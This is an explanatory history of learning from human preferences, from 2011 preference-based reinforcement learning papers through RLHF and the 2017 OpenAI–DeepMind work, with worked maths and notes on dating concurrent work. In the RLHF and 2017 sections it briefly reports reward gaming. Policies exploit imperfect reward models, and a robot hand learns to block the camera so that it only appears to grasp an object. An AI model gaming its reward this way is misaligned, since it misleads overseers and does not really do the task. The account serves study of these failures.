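# Parallel invention in learning from human preferences, from preference-based reinforcement learning to DPO

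## What is learning from human preferences, and how is a match dated?

Learning from human preferences is a family of methods for training AI systems. People pick the better of two outputs for the same task, and the system learns to produce more outputs like the ones they pick. Early work applied these methods to simulated robots and video games. From about 2019, researchers also applied them to language models, the systems behind today's chatbots. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (Winata, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) lists GPT-4, Gemini and Claude among the commercial models whose developers have used them.

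Several steps in this history have more than one claimant. Sometimes two groups published much the same idea within a short time, and sometimes an outside team reproduced a company's result from its paper. Telling these cases apart requires some knowledge of the method and careful checking of dates.

### Why people compare instead of scoring

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. The program, or *agent*, takes actions and receives a number, the *reward*, that measures how well it did. Its *policy* is its rule for choosing actions, and training adjusts the policy to increase the reward. A language model's policy is the set of probabilities it gives to possible responses to a prompt. Since the model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, the probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens,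 each given the text before it.

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, which is easy to specify in chess because the rules define a win. For most of what people want from an assistant, nobody knows how to write the formula. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, give the example of a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. One response suggests an apology, a reason and a new date. The other tells the student to say they were busy and that professors have to deal with it. Almost any reader can pick the better response, but it is much harder to write a function that rates the tact of every possible email. A crude function that counted apologies, for example, would give a high score to an email that only repeated "I'm sorry".

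Comparisons don't require raters to share a scale. When people score responses out of seven, different raters use the scale differently, and the same rater may grow stricter over an afternoon. Comparisons also take less skill than demonstrations, since a person can often recognize a good summary without being able to write one. But a comparison records only which output is better, not by how much or why. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) lists ratings, demonstrations and written critiques alongside comparisons as usable kinds of feedback, and developers do mix them.

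### From choices to scores

Reinforcement learning still needs a number, so something has to turn choices into scores. The usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each output has a hidden score $r$, and that the probability of a person preferring output A to output B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

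Suppose A has a score of 2 and B a score of 1. Then $e^2$ is about 7.39 and $e^1$ is about 2.72. Dividing 7.39 by their sum, 10.11, gives 0.73, so the model predicts that people will prefer A 73% of the time. The odds are 2.72 to 1, and the natural logarithm of those odds is 1, which is the gap between the scores. The prediction depends only on this gap, so scores of 102 and 101 also give 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

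Zeng and colleagues explain the formula with a model from the study of consumer and other choices. In this model, a person perceives each output's score with some random error and picks the one whose score looks higher. If the errors follow the Gumbel distribution, which has a bell-like curve, the model gives exactly the Bradley–Terry formula. Long before chatbots existed, researchers had used such models to describe how people tell apart sensory stimuli and choose between means of city transport.

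Under the model, people will therefore sometimes disagree. Two people who independently prefer A with 73% probability will agree with each other only about 61% of the time. The labelers in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, agreed somewhat more often than that, on about 73% of comparisons.

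The model cannot represent circular preferences. If people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, no set of scores will fit, because scores rank all outputs in a single order. Most of the methods in this history have this restriction. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) gives it as a reason to look for methods that don't rely on a single score for each output.

### The three stages of RLHF

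The standard way to use these scores is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ouyang and colleagues' version is a useful example because later work so often follows it. They started from GPT-3, a language model trained to predict the next token of internet text, and hired about 40 contractors as labelers.

The first stage is *supervised fine-tuning*. The labelers wrote good responses to about 13,000 prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate those responses. The resulting model usually attempts the task it is given, whereas the raw model might simply continue the text.

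Next comes the *reward model*. For some 33,000 prompts the labelers ranked between four and nine responses from best to worst. A ranking of four contains six preference pairs, and a ranking of nine contains 36. The researchers then took a fine-tuned language model, removed its last layer, and trained it to output one number for a prompt and response. For each pair, with $y_w$ the response that the labeler preferred and $y_l$ the other, training lowers the loss

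$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big),$$

where $x$ is the prompt. This is the Bradley–Terry formula again: the loss is small when the reward model had given a high probability to the choice that the labeler made. With scores of 2 and 1 the loss is 0.31 if the labeler chose the first response and 1.31 if the labeler chose the second, so a surprising choice moves the scores more.

In the final stage, the policy writes responses to fresh prompts, about 31,000 in this case, and the reward model scores each one. This stage uses no human labels. A reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) raises the probability of responses that score well. The reward model is only an estimate, however. When Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on some labelers' choices and tested them on other labelers' choices, the models predicted about 70% correctly. With enough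 training on the score alone, the policy will find odd responses that the reward model rates highly but that no person would like.

The remedy is a penalty for straying. The researchers keep a frozen copy of the fine-tuned model, the *reference model*, and charge the policy for moving its probabilities away from that copy. The measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

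It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they part. The full objective is then

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) \Big].$$

Training maximizes the average, over the prompts, of the score minus $\beta$ times the model's distance from the reference model. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly that distance is penalized.

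For example, suppose there are only two possible responses, with scores of 2 and 1, the reference model gives each a probability of one half, and $\beta$ is 1. Raising the probability of the better response to 90% increases the average score by 0.40 and incurs a penalty of 0.37, a small net gain. Raising it to 100% increases the score by 0.50 but incurs a penalty of 0.69, which is worse than staying at one half. The best policy gives the better response a probability between 50% and 100%. An exact formula for this policy exists, and it became important in 2023.

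RLHF had made GPT-3 worse at some public language benchmarks, so for InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues added another term to the training objective that mixed in some of the original next-token training. This reversed much of the decline. Labs have also varied almost every other part of the method, which is one reason it can be hard to decide whether two groups did the same thing.

### Concurrent work, follow-ups and replications

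When a second group publishes something close to a first group's result, it may be concurrent work, a follow-up or a replication. *Concurrent work* is work a group finished before it could have used the other group's result. A *follow-up* cites the earlier result and extends or varies it. A *replication* is an attempt by outsiders to reproduce a published result with its original method. The *lag* is the time from the first public version of a result to the first public version of its match.

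Authors use the word "concurrent" more loosely than this, sometimes for papers that share an author. In the InstructGPT paper, Ouyang and colleagues call a 2021 paper on language assistants concurrent. The 2021 paper's first author, Amanda Askell, is also an author of the InstructGPT paper, for work done at OpenAI before moving to Anthropic. This does not mean that either paper copied the other, but the shared author makes it hard to treat them as independent discoveries.

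Conferences have their own definition of concurrent work, meant to keep reviewing fair. NeurIPS (2025), one of the main machine-learning conferences, treated papers that appeared online after March 1 of that year as concurrent with its submissions, and did not expect authors to compare their work with them. NeurIPS (2026) kept the March 1 cut-off but asks authors to cite and discuss such papers, and to run comparisons where feasible. It also counts any paper that influenced a submission as prior work, however recent. That rule is closer to what a historian wants to know, but only the authors can say for certain what influenced them.

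### What a date can show

Most papers in this field appear first on arXiv, an online archive where researchers can post work before journal publication. According to its help page *Submission Version Availability*, arXiv records when each paper was submitted and keeps every public version, partly so that others can verify who was first. But it displays the newest version by default, and readers sometimes mistake that version's date for the original one. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, by the RAND researchers Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), lists the paper on direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains on preference pairs without reinforcement learning, under July 29, 2024, the date of its third version. The paper's arXiv identifier shows that it was first submitted in May 2023, and a reader who relied on the later date would place DPO after several of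 its own follow-ups.

Even the arXiv identifier gives only an approximate date. It records the month in which arXiv announced the paper. According to the arXiv help page *Availability of submissions*, moderation can delay the announcement until a later month than the submission. This delay is negligible for lags of a year, but the submission timestamps matter when two papers appear within days of each other.

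The first public version may also be somewhere else. OpenAI's blog post *Aligning language models to follow instructions* described the InstructGPT method on January 27, 2022, five weeks before the arXiv version of March 4. The sound rule is therefore to date both groups' methods by their earliest public descriptions, in whatever form.

Other dates provide secondary evidence. A conference deadline shows that a submitted paper existed in some form by that day, even if the public saw it only months later. A code release shows when outsiders could run the method, which matters most for replications, since rebuilding a system from a paper alone is much harder.

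Dates like these can sometimes rule out copying. If a paper was public before its rival, its authors cannot have taken the idea from the rival's published text. If the second paper followed within days and reports long experiments, its authors must have already done most of the work. A gap of several months is consistent with either copying or independent invention, so the evidence has to come from citations, acknowledgements and the authors' own accounts. Private contact is harder to rule out, however short or long the gap. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues stress that an important method can leak through a casual conversation.

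No public date shows when the work was done. For example, OpenAI wrote in January 2022 that the InstructGPT models had been in beta testing for more than a year. A footnote in Ouyang and colleagues' paper states that the earlier versions had learned only from demonstrations, so the beta period doesn't show that RLHF was in a product by early 2021. The models that customers were using in January 2022 also came from a "slightly different" training method, which OpenAI promised to describe later.

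Some work is never published, so it has no publication date. Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances* reported that, after the release of ChatGPT, leading AI firms were asking employees to keep results secret and in some cases to stop publishing. The measured lag between two groups can therefore be too long, if the second group had the method for months before publishing, or too short, if the first group withheld it for a year.

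Lags matter not only for credit but also for estimating how long a laboratory could keep a lead by keeping a method secret. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this an insight's "shelf life" and put it anywhere from weeks to years, depending partly on how soon someone else finds the same thing. Concurrent work is better evidence of this than follow-up work, which starts from the published method. The value of a secret method is disputed. Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* doubts that AI companies have much "secret sauce", since models that anyone can download are not far behind the closed ones. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 models and attributed 80–90% of performance differences at the frontier to computing power, though among smaller models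 they found some developers up to 61 times more efficient than others. However, they measured performance mainly with exam-style questions, and preference training probably helps more on other tasks. For example, Ouyang and colleagues' labelers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

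## Were the preference-learning papers of 2011 and 2012 independent?

Researchers were training programs on comparisons long before the term RLHF existed. In *Connectionist Learning of Expert Preferences by Comparison Training*, presented in 1988, Gerald Tesauro trained a neural network to choose backgammon moves. The network was given two positions reachable with the same dice roll and learned to pick the one an expert preferred. Each expert move supplied many preference pairs, because the expert had chosen it over every other legal move. Tesauro trained on preference pairs, as RLHF does, but he used no reinforcement learning, and the program just played the move it ranked highest.

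Two decades later, other researchers had people train agents live. In Bradley Knox and Peter Stone's TAMER framework (2009), the forerunner of Deep TAMER, a person watched an agent play a game such as Tetris and signaled approval or disapproval of what it had just done. The agent learned to predict those signals and chose the action with the highest predicted approval. Patrick Pilarski and colleagues (2011) used a human signal directly as the reward to train the controller of a simulated prosthetic arm. In both projects, people rated behavior and never compared two alternatives.

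In September 2011, two groups published methods that used comparisons in reinforcement learning. Their papers appeared in the same volume of the proceedings of ECML PKDD, a European machine-learning conference. One group worked near Paris, the other in the German cities of Marburg and Darmstadt. Neither paper cited the other, and neither cited Tesauro, TAMER or Pilarski.

### Ranking whole behaviors

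In *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (2011), Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag wanted to train swarms of small, cheap robots. The designer of a swarm may know what the swarm should achieve but not what each robot must do. In that case, the designer can neither write a reward for a single robot nor demonstrate the right behavior. Simulators are also a poor fit, because the computation they need grows faster than the number of robots, and the manufactured robots differ from one another. But the designer can watch two attempts and tell which was better.

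Their algorithm repeats four steps:

1. The robot carries out a policy for a fixed number of time steps and logs its sensor readings and motor commands.
2. An expert ranks this run against the earlier ones.
3. The algorithm fits a scoring function to the ranking.
4. The robot tries out variations of its policy without consulting the expert. It selects the one with the highest score, after adding a bonus for behaving differently from earlier runs, and demonstrates that policy next.

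The policy is a small neural network, and the obvious approach would be to score its weights. This works badly because a tiny change in the weights can change the behavior completely. The algorithm instead sorts the logged moments into clusters of similar readings and describes each run by $\mu$, the list of the shares of time that the robot spent in each cluster. The score is a weighted sum, $\langle w, \mu\rangle$, and the weights $w$ come from minimizing

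$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|w\|^2 + C\sum_{i \succ j} \xi_{ij} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \langle w, \mu_i\rangle - \langle w, \mu_j\rangle \ge 1 - \xi_{ij}, \quad \xi_{ij} \ge 0,$$

where $i \succ j$ means that the expert preferred run $i$ to run $j$. The preferred run should win by at least one point. The term $\xi_{ij}$ measures any shortfall, and the constant $C$ sets how much a shortfall costs.

Suppose there are only two clusters, "path clear, wheels turning" and "wall ahead, wheels stopped". Run A spends 80% of its time in the first and 20% in the second, run B spends 30% and 70%, and the expert prefers A. If no shortfall is allowed, the smallest weights that fit are +1 and −1, which give A a score of 0.6 and B a score of −0.4. A new run that spends 90% of its time in the first cluster and 10% in the second scores 0.8, so it is worth demonstrating.

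This technique is a ranking support vector machine. Its loss, like the Bradley–Terry loss, depends only on the difference between two scores, but it gives no probability for the expert's choice and is zero once the preferred run scores at least one point higher.

Although Akrour and colleagues had doubts about simulators, they ran their experiments in one so that others could reproduce the results. They also replaced the expert with a fixed rule. In one task, a robot whose infrared sensors reached only 6 cm had to cross a maze, and the rule preferred whichever run came closer to the goal or reached it sooner. The robot needed 39 demonstrations on average to reach the goal, compared with 140 for a baseline that consulted the rule about every candidate policy without learning a score. On a second task, in which two robots had to explore an arena while staying near each other, the speed-up was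 about tenfold. In the maze task, the speed-up disappeared when the researchers fitted the score to the network's weights.

These are good results for so little feedback, but the feedback came from a rule, and a person might get bored or change their mind. The same three researchers later applied the approach to a small physical robot, the e-puck, in *On-board Robot Interactive Training*.

### Ranking the actions in one state

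*Preference-Based Policy Iteration* (Cheng, Fürnkranz and colleagues, 2011) came from preference learning, a branch of machine learning that predicts rankings. The paper took an existing reinforcement learning algorithm, approximate policy iteration, and changed the data the algorithm learns from.

The existing algorithm uses a simulator to try every available action in a sample of states (situations the agent might face). After each action, it follows the current policy to the end of the episode. It repeats these *roll-outs* to estimate the average total reward that follows each action. If one action beats all the others by a statistically significant margin, the algorithm records it as the correct action for that state. It then trains a classifier on the recorded actions to serve as the new policy, and repeats the process.

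This procedure wastes a lot of simulation. In a state where steering gently left and steering sharply left both work well but steering right is a disaster, no action is clearly the best, so the algorithm discards the whole state. Cheng and colleagues instead kept every significant pairwise result, which here gives two preferences, one for each left turn over the right turn. They trained a small model for each pair of actions and combined the models' votes to rank the actions in a new state. The new policy takes the top-ranked action.

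They tested this on two standard problems, balancing a pole on a cart and driving an underpowered car out of a valley, with between 3 and 17 actions to choose from. As the number of actions grew, the original algorithm found a good policy less often, while the preference version's success rate hardly changed. *Preference-based reinforcement learning* (Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2012), an extended journal version, measured how much of its sampled data each algorithm could use. With nine actions in the pole-balancing task, the original algorithm learned something from 27% of the states it sampled and the preference version from 78%.

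No human took part in these tests. The simulator already supplied an ordinary numerical reward, and preferences were a more efficient way to use it.

The group's other experiment came closer to doing without one. It used a published simulation of chemotherapy in which a patient receives a dose every month for six months. A higher dose shrinks the tumor but raises toxicity, and both tumor size and toxicity affect the risk of death. The simulation's creators had applied standard reinforcement learning to it, which required eight utility scores and four thresholds. Cheng and colleagues considered one of the scores, −60 for a patient's death, arbitrary.

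They replaced all of these numbers with a rule for comparing two courses of treatment. A course that the patient survives beats one that the patient does not. If the patient survives both, one course is better only if it is at least as good on both peak toxicity and final tumor size. Otherwise the two are incomparable, and the algorithm learns nothing from the pair. The Bradley–Terry model cannot represent incomparable courses, because it gives each one a score and any two scores can be compared.

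The researchers trained a policy on 1,000 simulated patients, tested it on 200 more, and compared it with four policies that each gave a fixed dose. Each fixed dose was better than the others in one respect and worse in another. The learned policy achieved a combination of toxicity and tumor size that no random mixture of the fixed doses could match. The conference paper already included this experiment. The journal version added a comparison of death rates, in which the learned policy did significantly better than the fixed doses and a random policy. The simulation describes chemotherapy in general rather than any particular cancer, so the result is evidence about the algorithm, not about treatment.

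The journal version also added a theory for ranking policies when some outcomes are incomparable and there is therefore no average reward to rank them by. Fürnkranz and colleagues call one policy better than another if, for every possible course of events, the first is at least as likely as the second to produce that course or a preferable one. Many pairs of policies remain incomparable under this definition, so there may be no single best policy.

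### A different use of the word "preference"

*Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* (Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis, 2011), a third paper at the conference, has less in common with these two than its title suggests. It infers the reward that an agent seems to be pursuing from the agent's actions, without using any comparisons. The title uses "preference elicitation" in its older sense from decision theory, where it means working out what somebody values.

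They assumed that the agent usually, but not always, picks good actions:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\eta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\eta Q(s,a')}},$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the total reward that the agent can expect after action $a$ in state $s$, and $\eta$ measures how reliably it picks the best action. Given this assumption and some observed behavior, their algorithm estimates which rewards are most probable. In random mazes and other small artificial problems, a policy trained on the estimated rewards did better than the agent that had supplied the demonstrations.

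With only two actions, this formula is the Bradley–Terry model, with $\eta Q$ as the score. So of the three papers, the one without comparisons was mathematically the closest to later reward models. But it used a different kind of data, so it does not count as a match for either of the others.

### What the dates and citations show

ECML PKDD set deadlines of April 12, 2011 for papers and June 12 for final versions, and the conference began on September 5. Both groups had therefore finished writing almost three months before the proceedings came out, so neither could have taken the idea from the other's published paper.

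The bibliographies also suggest that the two papers were independent. Akrour and colleagues listed 29 works and Cheng and colleagues 17, and no work is on both lists. The Paris group drew on robotics, evolutionary search and methods for learning rankings, while the German group drew on its own earlier research in preference learning and on policy iteration. Two papers with a common source would probably share a few references. The groups could still have talked at an earlier meeting, as the field was small. Cheng and colleagues, for example, took their test problems from a 2008 paper that Dimitrakakis had co-written. But nothing in the record suggests that such a conversation took place.

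It is less clear that the two groups invented the same thing. Fürnkranz and colleagues wrote in the journal version that the Paris group's framework was "quite similar to ours", since both combined preference learning with reinforcement learning and started from comparisons between trajectories (an agent's sequences of states and actions). But they noted that the Paris group learned to rank entire policies, whereas their own method learned to rank the actions available in a given state. The Paris group described the difference the same way in a 2012 paper.

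The groups independently reached the same view of what was wrong with numerical rewards but solved different problems, and neither algorithm could have replaced the other. Cheng and colleagues' algorithm needs a simulator that can start from any chosen state and replay it many times. Designers of robot swarms don't have one, which is why the Paris group developed its method. The Paris method requires an expert to judge every demonstration, so it can use only a few dozen, while Cheng and colleagues could generate thousands of preferences.

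That makes this a case of concurrent work, but a weaker one than the shared label suggests. The label also came partly from hindsight. When Busa-Fekete, Szörényi and colleagues introduced the field in *Preference-based reinforcement learning* (2014), they could describe both papers in one sentence as learning policies from pairwise comparisons. Cheng and Hüllermeier were co-authors, and the new method searched over whole policies, as the Paris group's had.

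Personal ties also came later. Akrour writes in *Programming Markovian Policies by Human Feedback* (2024) that he finished his doctorate in 2014 and then spent more than six years at the Technical University of Darmstadt, where Fürnkranz and Park had worked on the 2011 paper. He was in a different team, and the move doesn't show who knew whom in 2011.

### Follow-ups in 2012

After the proceedings were published, the groups read each other's work. The Paris group's sequel, *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012), discusses Cheng and colleagues' method and borrows their cancer simulation, but changes it so that the simulated expert prefers the treatment with the lower sum of tumor size and toxicity. Cheng and colleagues had wanted to avoid adding up measures in this way.

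The purpose of *APRIL* was to ask the expert fewer questions by choosing each demonstration more carefully. After a few rankings, many different sets of weights $w$ still fit the expert's answers. For a candidate run $u$ and the best run so far $u^*$, the algorithm estimates

$$\mathbb{E}_w\big[\max(\langle w, u\rangle, \langle w, u^*\rangle)\big],$$

the average over those weights of the score of whichever run is better. A run that is sure to be slightly worse than $u^*$ adds nothing to this quantity, whereas a run that might be much better adds something even if it will probably fail. Computing the average exactly is infeasible, so the algorithm approximates it by fitting the weights twice, once as if the expert had preferred the new run and once as if the expert had not.

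On both the cancer simulation and the car problem, *APRIL*'s policy took about 15 runs to match inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from expert behavior. Inverse reinforcement learning needed only two rounds on one problem and seven on the other, but it started with a complete expert demonstration. *APRIL* received a single bit of information per run, indicating whether that run was better than the previous best.

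In the same year, a third group, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli at Oregon State University, cited both of the 2011 papers in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* and explained how their own work differed. They objected that Cheng and colleagues relied on a known reward and had no interaction with an expert. They considered the Paris group's work closer to theirs, but thought its demonstrations had to be too long. In the Paris maze experiment, a run lasted 2,000 time steps. Wilson and colleagues showed the expert two clips that started from the same state, and in most of their tests a clip lasted 10 steps.

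They also wrote that the Paris method required experts to judge "approximate state visitation densities", meaning the shares of time that a robot spends in different states. This was a little unfair, because the algorithm uses those shares internally to describe a run, and the expert only has to watch the robot. The point about length is still valid, but Akrour and colleagues had partly anticipated it at the end of their 2011 paper. They suggested that an expert may be reacting to a fragment of a run, and proposed to work out which fragment. Wilson and colleagues used the simpler solution of asking about fragments directly.

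Their method assumes that the expert has some ideal policy in mind and prefers the clip that looks more like what that policy would have done. Let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be the average distances between the two clips and clips produced by the ideal policy. The probability that the expert prefers the first clip is then

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d_2 - d_1}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\sigma$ sets how noisy the expert's choices are. This is a close relative of the Bradley–Terry model, with a normal curve in place of the logistic one. For a gap of 1, with $\sigma$ also equal to 1, it gives 84%, compared with 73% under Bradley–Terry. It allows for an expert who makes mistakes, most often when the clips are hard to tell apart. The Paris group's scoring function tolerates inconsistent rankings but has no such model of where they come from.

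The learner begins with a broad range of guesses about the ideal policy and narrows it with each answer, using Bayes' rule. Wilson and colleagues tried two ways to choose the next question. One draws two policies from the current range and asks about them if they behave differently enough. The other generates many possible questions and picks the one whose answer should change the learner's guesses the most. On the car problem, 50 questions chosen the second way worked as well as more than 500 random ones. But on two of the four test problems, random questions did almost as well. In one of these, a swinging two-link robot, 25 random questions were enough to find the ideal policy.

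Again, a program answered the questions instead of human judges. It had access to a good policy and made errors according to the same formula that the learner assumed. These conditions were ideal for the method, which probably needed fewer questions than it would with real people, whose mistakes follow no known formula. Knox and Stone had used human trainers three years earlier, but the researchers who worked with comparisons had not yet done so in their main experiments.

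Wilson and colleagues describe their paper as a follow-up to the work of 2011. Their paper and *APRIL* don't cite each other, although both use a Bayesian calculation, or an approximation to one, to choose the most useful comparison. *APRIL* appeared at ECML-PKDD 2012, which required abstracts by April 19, and the Paris group posted it on arXiv in August. Wilson and colleagues presented their paper in December at NIPS (now NeurIPS), which had closed to submissions in early June. So each group had probably done its work before it could have read the other's. This second coincidence is less surprising than the one in 2011, since both groups had read the same Paris paper, whose most obvious drawback was how much of the expert's time its method required.

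### The lags

The two 2011 papers were first published at the same time, partly because conferences publish all their accepted papers together.

The later lags are easier to interpret. Fürnkranz and colleagues submitted their journal version on November 7, 2011, two months after the conference. After review and revision, it was published on August 10, 2012, eleven months after the conference, in a special issue of selected conference papers. *APRIL* also appeared eleven months after the conference, and Wilson and colleagues, the first outsiders to publish a close variant, followed four months later. They used a choice between two short clips. Four and a half years later, in 2017, Christiano and colleagues used the same format to train deep neural networks, this time with people making the choices.

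## How fast was deep reinforcement learning from human preferences matched after 2017?

Up to 2012, researchers had tried comparison-based reinforcement learning mostly on small problems, with a program standing in for the human judge. In June 2017, the AI laboratories OpenAI and DeepMind jointly published a version that used paid human judges, neural networks and video games. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gave the technical account. The lags below are measured from June 12, when DeepMind published a blog post about the work, *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017).

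### How the system works

Three processes run at the same time, and none waits for the others:

1. The agent acts in its environment, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its policy to increase the reward that a neural network predicts.
2. The system picks pairs of clips from the agent's behavior, each one to two seconds long, and shows them to a person. The person chooses the better clip, declares a tie or answers "can't tell".
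3. The neural network, called the reward predictor, trains on all the answers so far.

The person judges a whole clip, but reinforcement learning needs a reward at every step. Christiano and colleagues therefore took a clip's score to be the sum of the predicted rewards $\hat r$ for its steps, and put these sums into the Bradley–Terry model:

$$\hat P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(o^2_t, a^2_t)},$$

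where $o_t$ is what the agent observes at step $t$ of clip $\sigma$ and $a_t$ is the action it takes. Suppose that each clip has four steps, and that the network predicts a reward of 0.5 for every step of the first and 0.25 for every step of the second. The sums are 2 and 1, so the first clip should win 73% of the time. If the person picks the second, training pushes its predicted rewards up and those of the first clip down. Nobody tells the network which moment decided the matter, but over hundreds of comparisons the moments that keep turning up in winning clips earn higher rewards.

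People also sometimes press the wrong key, so the researchers assumed that 10% of answers are random, which changes the predicted probability from $\hat P$ to $0.9\hat P + 0.05$. One slip on an obvious pair can then add at most $-\log 0.05$, or about 3, to the loss, whereas without this assumption it could add an unlimited amount.

The system usually trains an *ensemble* of three reward predictors, each on its own random sample of the answers, and averages their normalized predictions. To choose its questions, it draws ten times as many candidate pairs as it needs and shows the person those on which the predictors disagree most. This substitutes for estimating how useful each answer would be, as the Paris group had tried to do in *APRIL*, and takes less computation.

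The reward for a given action keeps changing because the predictor keeps learning. The researchers chose *on-policy* algorithms, which learn only from the current policy's behavior and discard older experience. This avoids training on out-of-date rewards but requires a lot of simulation.

### What 700 comparisons could teach

In the main experiments, the agent never saw the real reward. Contractors read a short description of the task and then compared pairs of clips, taking three to five seconds per pair. With 700 comparisons, or less than an hour of work, the agent did nearly as well on eight simulated robotics tasks as ordinary reinforcement learning with the real reward. Comparisons from a program that always preferred the clip with the higher real reward were sometimes no better for training than the contractors', and at most about twice as efficient. On one task, a four-legged "ant",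 the contractors' comparisons worked clearly better, apparently because they had been told to favor clips in which the robot stood upright.

Each Atari game took 5,500 comparisons, or about five hours of human time, and the results were uneven. In the racing game Enduro, the agent trained on contractors' comparisons outscored one trained with the same algorithm on the game's real score. An agent exploring at random rarely passes another car, but the contractors rewarded progress toward passing one. In Q*bert, the agent trained on human comparisons never got past the first level. In Breakout and Space Invaders, even agents trained on error-free comparisons from a program scored lower than those trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. Each human result comes from a single run, so small differences between them mean little.

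The 5,500 comparisons, each between two 25-step clips, contained 275,000 steps in total, about 0.55% of the 50 million on which an Atari agent trained. Christiano and colleagues estimated that such a run cost about $25 for computing and $36 for labor at the US minimum wage. They concluded that cutting the number of labels further would bring diminishing returns.

The best-known result was a backflip by a simulated one-legged robot, a task with no existing reward function. Training took about 900 comparisons, less than an hour of a person's time, and about 70 hours of simulated experience. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function by hand, and it produced a less elegant flip. However, the researchers themselves compared the clips, and the evidence of success is a video because the task has no score.

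OpenAI's post also describes a failure in which a robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place its hand between the object and the camera. The judges rewarded this because the robot appeared to be holding the object. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick lines to the scene that made depth easier to see.

Christiano and colleagues then removed parts of the system one at a time, with a program supplying the labels. When all the labels came from the start of training, the predictor was never trained on the situations a better agent reaches, so its errors there went uncorrected. In Pong this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to win any, so it kept the same rally going forever. Single frames were much less informative than clips. On the robotics tasks, learning from comparisons worked much better than learning from exact numerical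 scores, but in Atari neither was consistently better. On some tasks, choosing questions by disagreement gave worse results than choosing them at random.

### What the 2017 paper inherited

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" presents itself as a follow-up to earlier work. It states that its algorithm follows "the same basic approach" as the Paris group's and that its way of asking for feedback closely follows Wilson and colleagues', and it names scale as its contribution.

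Scaling up required substantial changes, though. A weighted sum of hand-designed features, like the Paris group's score, does not work for raw video. By showing short clips instead of whole runs, Christiano and colleagues could collect about a hundred times as many comparisons for less than ten times as much human time. Their clips start from different situations, unlike Wilson and colleagues' clips, so the system does not need a simulator that can be reset at will. They instructed contractors to ignore how the agent had reached the situation at the start of a clip.

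### Other work from 2017

Several groups were teaching agents with human feedback at the time. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues had introduced the COACH algorithm in January 2017, in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*. The paper begins with an experiment in which online participants trained a virtual dog to walk to a goal, rating each step from −50 to 50. In the last round, every dog took the same mediocre route. Participants whose dog had earlier behaved badly gave its first step +9.8 on average, while those whose dog had already been taking that route gave the same step −18.3. TAMER and similar methods treat feedback on an action as independent of the agent's earlier behavior, but participants were apparently rating whether the dog had improved.

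COACH therefore treats the signal as an estimate of the *advantage*,

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s),$$

where $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the total reward to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following policy $\pi$, and $V^\pi(s)$ is the total to expect from following $\pi$ throughout. Once the agent always takes a good action, that action's advantage is zero, so the trainer can stop praising it without the agent unlearning it. One of the researchers used COACH to teach a wheeled robot five behaviors, such as following a ball, in under two minutes each. With TAMER, the robot tended to forget old behaviors as it learned new ones.

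COACH and the OpenAI–DeepMind system are concurrent work on the same broad problem. Christiano and colleagues cited COACH but did not use its method, because a COACH agent learns only while a trainer is giving feedback, and an Atari agent needs thousands of hours of practice.

Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues presented a more similar method at a robotics conference in July. Their paper, *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2017), also described learning a reward from choices between two trajectories. They used comparisons for a familiar reason, which is that people find it hard to demonstrate some behaviors, such as an aggressive driving maneuver, or to rate them with a number. Their algorithm keeps a probability distribution over possible reward functions, and each answer makes some of them less likely. It constructs each pair of trajectories so that the answer should rule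 out as many of the possibilities as it can. They proved a bound on the number of questions needed, found in a driving simulation that the method learned faster than versions without active selection or without constructed questions, and ran a study with human users.

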